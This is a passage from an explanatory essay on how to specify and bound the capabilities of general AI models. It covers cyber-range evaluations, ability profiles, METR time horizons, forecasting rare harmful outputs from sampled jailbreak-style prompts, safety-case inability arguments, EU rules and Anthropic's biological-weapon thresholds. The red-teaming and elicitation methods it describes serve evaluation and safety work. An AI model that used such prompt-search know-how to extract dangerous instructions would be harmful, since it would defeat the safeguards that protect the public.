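Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

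The successes came under particular test conditions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Sol's failures, also, are evidence only about Sol with that scaffold and that budget. They did not establish a limit on OpenAI's models in general, since the next model could break into a well-protected network. Sol's record would have given little warning of this, because a score of zero on a network like this shows no trend to extrapolate.

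A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, found a less abrupt change between the same two generations. Its FrontierCyber test asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, so the labels didn't predict where it would fail. The zeros in the last row are a useful negative result for both models, but they aren't enough to conclude that a third model would fail too.

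OpenAI had already encountered the limits of such evidence before it released Astra. Its safety rules define a Critical level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. After preliminary tests, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level. It did not say that Astra had reached it, but a developer that cannot rule out a capability has no upper limit to put in the specification, and has to rely on safeguards that would be adequate even if the model had that capability.

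## Can measured abilities predict performance on tasks nobody has tested?

An evaluator can spend months trying to get a model to break into networks and still not know how well it drafts contracts. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one reasoning test usually do well on others, presumably because the tests draw on the same ability. If a few underlying abilities also account for most of a model's scores, a specification could give a short profile of those abilities instead of a long list of tasks. To predict performance on a new task, a reader would work out what it demands and compare that with the profile.

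Item-response theory, which psychologists use to score exams, turns this into a formula:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here, a is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the question, and k determines how sharply success falls as questions get harder. When a equals d, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in legal reasoning and k is 1.5. Even if nobody has tested the model on these particular questions, the formula predicts a chance of success of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, on a question of difficulty 3 and about 18% on a question of difficulty 5.

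Predicting performance on a task still requires knowing how difficult the task is. An ordinary item-response model estimates difficulty from earlier answers, so a question that most test-takers get wrong counts as hard. A task that a user has just invented has no earlier answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that most methods of this kind therefore can't predict success on new questions. The estimates can also change when new models join the comparison.

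### One number for a whole model

The Epoch Capabilities Index is Epoch AI's aggregate measure of a language model's capability. GPT-4o scores 129.3, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0. The index separates generations of models well but is less useful for comparing models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 Pro is only 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5, and each model's confidence interval is about 11 points wide.

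A buyer can't learn much about how a model will do on a particular task from its score on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 both score 147.1, but they may well succeed on different tasks. Epoch AI also gives GPT-5.5 the same score at low reasoning effort as at the highest setting, so the score doesn't account for reasoning effort. A high score also doesn't mean a model is ready for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

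### Rating a question before anyone answers it

Zhou and colleagues address the problem of unknown difficulty by rating each question from its text. They wrote 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. They used GPT-4o to apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

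A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, excluding questions that demand more on another scale. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Padding the test with hard questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

A profile can also explain a failure that an average would hide. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question that requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on them. The model's average is higher than the question's, but the model will probably fail because it is two levels short on the second ability.

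For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a small program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The program averaged 84% on questions from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks left out of its training, and 75% when entire benchmarks were left out. On those benchmarks, its predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by about four percentage points on average. A fine-tuned language model did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, and took 300 hours to train for each of the 15 models, compared with four seconds for the program.

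Six of the ratings predicted performance about as well as the full set. That is good evidence for the idea of a short profile, at least for exam-style questions in text. But 75% is far from a guarantee. The drop on new benchmarks was also largest for reasoning models, partly because the collection had few questions hard enough for them. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and even fewer of the questions would be hard for today's models.

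This method should help with tasks like the archivist's filing code. An evaluator could rate the task without running the model, and the task would presumably score low on almost everything except unusualness. The prediction would then depend heavily on how well the model handles unusual tasks, which is what a user of in-context learning wants to know.

A profile can't reveal a weakness in an ability that was left out when someone chose its scales. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much finer division into 14 domains and 91 subskills, adapted from research on human cognition. Fang, Wo and colleagues used it to classify 15,934 papers about language models, and found that six of the domains appeared in fewer than 2% of the papers. In most domains, one subskill appeared in at least nine papers out of ten. A developer who relied on published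 tests would therefore have little to put in many parts of the profile.

The taxonomy helps find such gaps, but it can't predict a score, because it contains no tests or levels of difficulty. Its creators have not validated the links it proposes between skills. Its 14 domains don't include hacking, chemistry or learning a new task from a prompt, although some subskills may overlap with these.

### Difficulty in human hours

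METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by the time a task takes a person. It hires professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they need. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits the same kind of curve to each model's results. With difficulty on a logarithmic scale, the formula becomes

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

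where t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. (The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.) Suppose h is 40 hours and k is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task must be no longer than about 24 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week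 and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is better established than the individual values. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

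The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

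METR estimated GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group, and a user can't tell from the horizon which group a new task belongs to.

The horizon is also weak evidence of how models perform on other kinds of work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its November tests included some that require judgement, and models did worse on them. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

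In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But gaps near this size would make a horizon measured on tidy software tasks a poor guide to performance on ordinary research work.

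### What 300 failures can show

A developer who wants to know how often customers will get a model to do something harmful can skip abilities and take a random sample. Suppose she draws 300 prompts from customers' requests and the model never produces a harmful answer. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if n prompts produce no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. This is the same calculation as for the 300 substitution alphabets, except that there the model always succeeded.

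Even with a limit of 1%, a product that receives a million such requests a day could give 10,000 harmful answers daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would have to test about three million prompts.

The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. A prompt-reachable capability depends on the best prompt, which a random sample will almost certainly miss. Suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that works every time. The chance that 300 random requests include it is 0.03%, but anyone who discovers the phrase can use it as often as they like. Random sampling therefore can't replace the best-effort elicitation that AISI carries out.

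### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small sample of prompts by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows an unwanted behaviour. This chance can be small but still matter, because a model that refuses a request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. When the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, researchers can calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, even if it is far too small to observe by sampling.

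The most effective prompt in a large sample will usually be more effective than the best one in a small sample. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a regular pattern:

> −log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and C and c are constants. The researchers fit the pattern to the ten most effective prompts in the test set and then extend it. In an invented example with base-10 logarithms, C = 32 and c = 0.3, the results are roughly as follows:

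| Number of prompts | Chance that the best one works on a single try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts would have seen no harmful answers and nothing close to one. She could still have learned from the forecast that somebody trying 100,000 prompts would probably find one that produces a harmful answer a tenth of the time.

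Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%.

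Over all the combinations, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large errors presumably involved tiny probabilities, since the forecasts differed from the true probabilities by less than 0.02 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the prompts.

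Many prompts that are each unlikely to work can together pose a serious risk. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting harmful instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The method can also forecast this combined risk.

Like the 3/n rule, the forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who learn from each refusal and change their approach, or users who find new uses for a model. They also checked the forecasts only up to a few hundred thousand requests, while popular models answer billions a day. The method works best for estimating how much risk comes from a larger volume of the same kind of use, and a specification that includes such a forecast should describe the prompts used to make it.

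### Easy questions and consistent answers

If a model's ability is 5 and k is 1.5, the item-response formula gives it a 99.8% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1. Real models are less dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

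The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8% and the best scored 92.4%. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, and a specification that gives only the single-try score doesn't show it.

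The 85.8% probably understates performance on easy questions in general, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they also looked for failures that would seem absurd.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The scales that Zhou and colleagues used cover only text, so a model could score very high on all 18 and still miscount the mugs. An evaluator could add a scale for vision, but she would first have to know that vision was a problem.

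A profile also describes only the model that took the tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about 5 hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Some of this increase may be noise, since the newer model's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but by November the leading models had horizons of a working week.

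Scores on individual benchmarks can change even more suddenly than the horizon, as the ARC-AGI-3 score did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A developer therefore has to measure the profile again for each new model.

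## What can a capability specification for a general model say instead of a list?

After testing a general model, a developer needs to report the results in statements that a buyer or a regulator can rely on. These statements can take three forms. A finding records that the model did a particular task with a particular prompt. A general description covers a family of tasks, including ones nobody has tried, up to a stated difficulty and length. A bounded denial records that the model did not do X under budget B with elicitation method E.

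| Form | Invented example | What would refute it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Solved 180 of 200 tax questions with this prompt | Clearly worse results from the same prompt on fresh questions | Holds until the weights, prompt or software change |
| General description | Correctly applies at least 95% of substitution alphabets given in the prompt, to words of up to 12 letters | A random sample from the family with a clearly lower success rate | Becomes less useful as people's tasks drift away from the family |
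| Bounded denial | Did not take over the test network in 20 attempts of 10 million tokens each, with fine-tuning and three scaffolds | A success under the same conditions | Can become misleading overnight, when somebody finds a better method |

A list of findings is never complete, but its entries remain true when a customer discovers that the model can do something else, such as date old photographs. Readers go wrong only if they assume the model lacks a capability because it isn't listed.

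A general description is more useful to a buyer than a list because it can cover her task even if nobody has tested the model on it, but it is also easier to get wrong. It has to give a success rate and explain how the evaluator drew the test cases. "Strong at legal reasoning" does neither, so no result could contradict it. Ability profiles and METR's time horizons are more careful general descriptions, since they predict a success rate from a task's difficulty.

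Read literally, a bounded denial reports only that the model failed to do X in a particular test. A later success with a better scaffold leaves that report true but refutes the conclusion most readers will have drawn, that the model can't do X. How strongly the denial supports that conclusion depends on how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to do X.

A finding that a model can do a task also applies to larger budgets, while a finding that it can't applies to smaller ones. For example, a model that succeeds with 4,000 tokens of output can succeed with 40,000, provided that it can leave the rest unused. It therefore makes sense to test for useful abilities on small budgets and for dangerous ones on large budgets.

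### The inability argument

Bounded denials matter most in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers update them from the start of a system's development until they decommission it.

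Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four arguments that a developer of advanced AI could make, and compare them to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control) or be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). Only the first is purely a claim about capability. It runs roughly as follows:

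1. A red team, which is a group of testers who think like attackers, identifies ways in which users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe.
2. The team designs proxy tasks. These are safe stand-ins, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
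6. The red team is about as good as users and AI systems at finding dangerous plans.

In-context learning weakens the fifth step most directly. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that can't help to make a biological weapon until its developer trains it on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. An agent that keeps notes might gain a similar ability from such conversations without any change to its weights. They suggest, among other remedies, forecasting a model's abilities from the amount of computation used in training. Such a forecast wouldn't account for anything an agent later learns from its notes, because the amount of training computation stays the same.

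The sixth step is weaker too, because the red team has to compete with everyone who can write a prompt. Clymer and colleagues accept that the red team will inevitably miss some threats. Users can also paste in documents that the red team never had, and CL-bench showed that a model may need such documents to succeed at a task.

Their answer is a margin of safety. If a model can't manage even much easier versions of a dangerous task, a somewhat better prompt or scaffold probably won't make it dangerous. This works well for GPT-2, one of their examples, but less well for a model near the threshold. It also assumes that tasks people find easier are easier for models. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy problems in Irregular's FrontierCyber test than on the hard ones, so failing the easy ones would not have reliably indicated a margin of safety.

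Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but doubt that they will work for very capable systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Inability arguments may already fail for cyberattacks, now that GPT-6 Astra has broken into AISI's hardest test network.

### A template for cyberattacks

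Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. They start from the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it down until test results can support each part:

- The broad claim requires that the model can't help in certain scenarios. In one, a technically skilled person with no security expertise uses it to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
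- "Can't help" means that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.
- The evaluator tests this with hacking puzzles, after measuring how well people at both levels do on them without the model.
- The evaluator also has to show that the puzzles resemble real attacks and that the test drew out the model's full ability.

Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the puzzles alone and apprentices solve 40%. The claim that the model does not raise non-experts to apprentice level holds if non-experts with the model solve 20%, and fails if they solve 45%. The apprentices' score is therefore a threshold with a practical meaning, although volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers.

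The argument by Goemans and colleagues includes "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, an evaluator may be tempted to choose puzzles that the model does badly on, or a hostile state with a private collection of software flaws could fine-tune the model on better examples than the evaluator had. For the most serious attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving prompts, tools and training until no known approach would predictably bring a large gain. Because this covers only approaches known at the time, any claim that a model lacks a capability depends on when it was made.

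The template treats the argument's parts as simply true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could assign them probabilities. The effect can be large. If each of the six steps in the inability argument has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is

> 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

A false step doesn't mean that a catastrophe will follow, only that the argument no longer rules one out.

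The template also has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which together include every possible attack by definition. The developer lists and tests the conventional scenarios, monitors how people use the model for signs of novel attacks, and commits to revising the safety case if one turns up. The list is complete only because it includes a category that no one can test in advance. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete is perhaps the core challenge for such safety cases.

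### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its generality, the property that makes it hard to specify. Under Article 3(63), as quoted in Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, such a model "displays significant generality" and can do many different kinds of task well, however the developer brings it to market. Others must also be able to build the model into a variety of products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models as a typical example because they can produce many kinds of content.

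As a capability statement, this would be general, specifying no task family, level of difficulty or success rate. That is reasonable for a definition, which only has to determine whom the law covers.

The detailed demands are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It is voluntary, and the European Commission has found it an adequate way to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced ones. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four dangers that the Code singles out:

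- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers who sign the Code must work out how each risk they identify could lead to real harm, then analyse that risk using model evaluations and other evidence. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rules, those evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match both the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects others to use it. Elicitation can include adjusting the computing power a model may use per answer, adding scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning the model.

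In effect, the Code governs how developers choose B and E in a bounded denial. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows a method simpler than the state of the art only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. A test can therefore fall behind the standard when elicitation methods improve, even if the model hasn't changed.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents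 such developers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they can sign the Code or meet its requirements in another way. Developers must fulfil the legal duties behind the Code in either case.

### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

Developers also set thresholds of their own. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, which it applied to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026:

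| Threshold | What the model would have to be able to do | Verdict on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Treated as having it |
| CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon of this kind | Not crossed |

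Anthropic considers it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it assumes that Mythos 5.1 does. A specification can reasonably include such an assumption, as long as readers can tell it apart from a test result.

Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 does not meet CB-2 rests largely on expert judgement. Specialists worked with the model, mostly using an earlier version without its usual refusals, and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also cites the model's weakness at producing novel ideas, its poor strategic judgement and its tendency to make mistakes that take expertise to catch.

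Evidence that is harder to interpret comes from an exercise in which five teams, each pairing biologists with AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise agree that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That sounds uncomfortably close to CB-2, though the specialists were not necessarily world leaders. Five teams are also too few to establish much. Even if the specialist teams had taken the top two places, luck alone would produce that ranking one time in ten.

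Anthropic called its June verdict that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than those on its previous models. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but asks what result would have changed it. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 in a similar exercise would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Without a stated limit, a reader can't tell whether 15 days is well below the threshold or just under it.

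Anthropic is more precise about automated research. It reached a negative verdict on Mythos 5.1 partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress. METR has since estimated that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have decided differently for Mythos 5.2. Whether or not he is right, a numerical criterion gives both sides something to measure.

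Thresholds can also change between tests. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect in May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. "CB-2 not crossed" may therefore mean different things before and after the revision, so a specification should cite the version of the threshold it used.

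### Is a short list of dangers enough?

Neither the Code nor Anthropic's thresholds are meant to describe everything a model can do. That seems right for deciding whether a model makes a known kind of catastrophe more likely. Showing convincingly that a model can't do something takes months of expert work, so nobody could do it for every task. The list of abilities that could help kill thousands of people is also much shorter than the list of all abilities.

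The main risk is that the short list leaves out a danger. For example, a model's ability to predict whether a defendant will reoffend doesn't fit any of the Code's four categories, but a court that relied on it could do serious harm. Developers who follow the Code have to consider other systemic risks, but they can test only for those they think of. For the rest, they depend on noticing problems after release, as Goemans and colleagues do with novel attacks.

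A short list of dangers is also nearly useless to most customers. The archivist wants to know whether a model will file her letters correctly, and she can't learn that from its CB-2 verdict. An ordinary data sheet might be enough if she bought one of Drexler's narrow services, but for a general model she needs a general description along with its limits.

### One entry, filled in

Here is what such an entry could look like. The model and all the figures are invented.

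| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Example-4, weights of September 14, 2026, high reasoning effort |
| Task family | Read a filing rule in English and the details of one letter, then write the letter's code. A published program generates the rules, which have 1 to 16 clauses |
| Success threshold | Exactly the right code in at least 90% of fresh cases |
| Prompt budget | One instruction of up to 500 tokens, the same for every case, plus up to 1,500 tokens for the rule and the letter |
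| Output budget | 4,000 tokens including reasoning, one attempt |
| Tools | None, and no notes from earlier chats |
| Elicitation effort | 60 instructions compared on 200 practice cases, and a copy fine-tuned on 2,000 solved cases |
| Result for 1 to 8 clauses | 388 of 400 correct, or 97.0% (95% interval 94.8% to 98.3%). Threshold met |
| Result for 9 to 16 clauses | 212 of 400 correct, or 53.0% (48.1% to 57.8%). Fine-tuned copy: 251 of 400, or 62.8% (57.9% to 67.3%). Threshold not met |
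| Not tested | Working out a rule from examples; rules in other languages |
| Date of test | November 2 to 6, 2026 |
| Void if | The weights, reasoning effort, output limit or tools change; test cases turn up in the training data; or someone reaches 90% on the longer rules within the budget |

The entry describes in general terms what the model does with short rules and makes a bounded denial about long ones. Each case includes its rule, and the instruction stays the same across cases, so the evaluator can't put the answers into the prompt. Each of the 400 cases in a group uses a different rule. A model that misreads a rule will probably get every letter tested with it wrong, so testing 40 rules on ten letters each, though less work, would make the interval look narrower than it should.

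The intervals matter as well as the scores. If the threshold had been 95%, the model's 97.0% on short rules would have been above it, but the lower end of the interval is 94.8%, so the evaluator would have needed more cases to be confident that the model passed.

Most of the events in the last row affect only half of the entry. If the developer adds a code interpreter, the denial no longer applies, because the model could write a short program to apply a rule with 16 clauses. The result for short rules still holds for anyone who leaves the interpreter off. If the developer cuts the output limit to 1,000 tokens, the result for short rules needs a new test, but the denial still stands. If test cases leaked into the training data, that would undermine the high score on short rules but make the failure on long ones more convincing. If the weights change, the whole entry is void and the evaluator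 has to start again.
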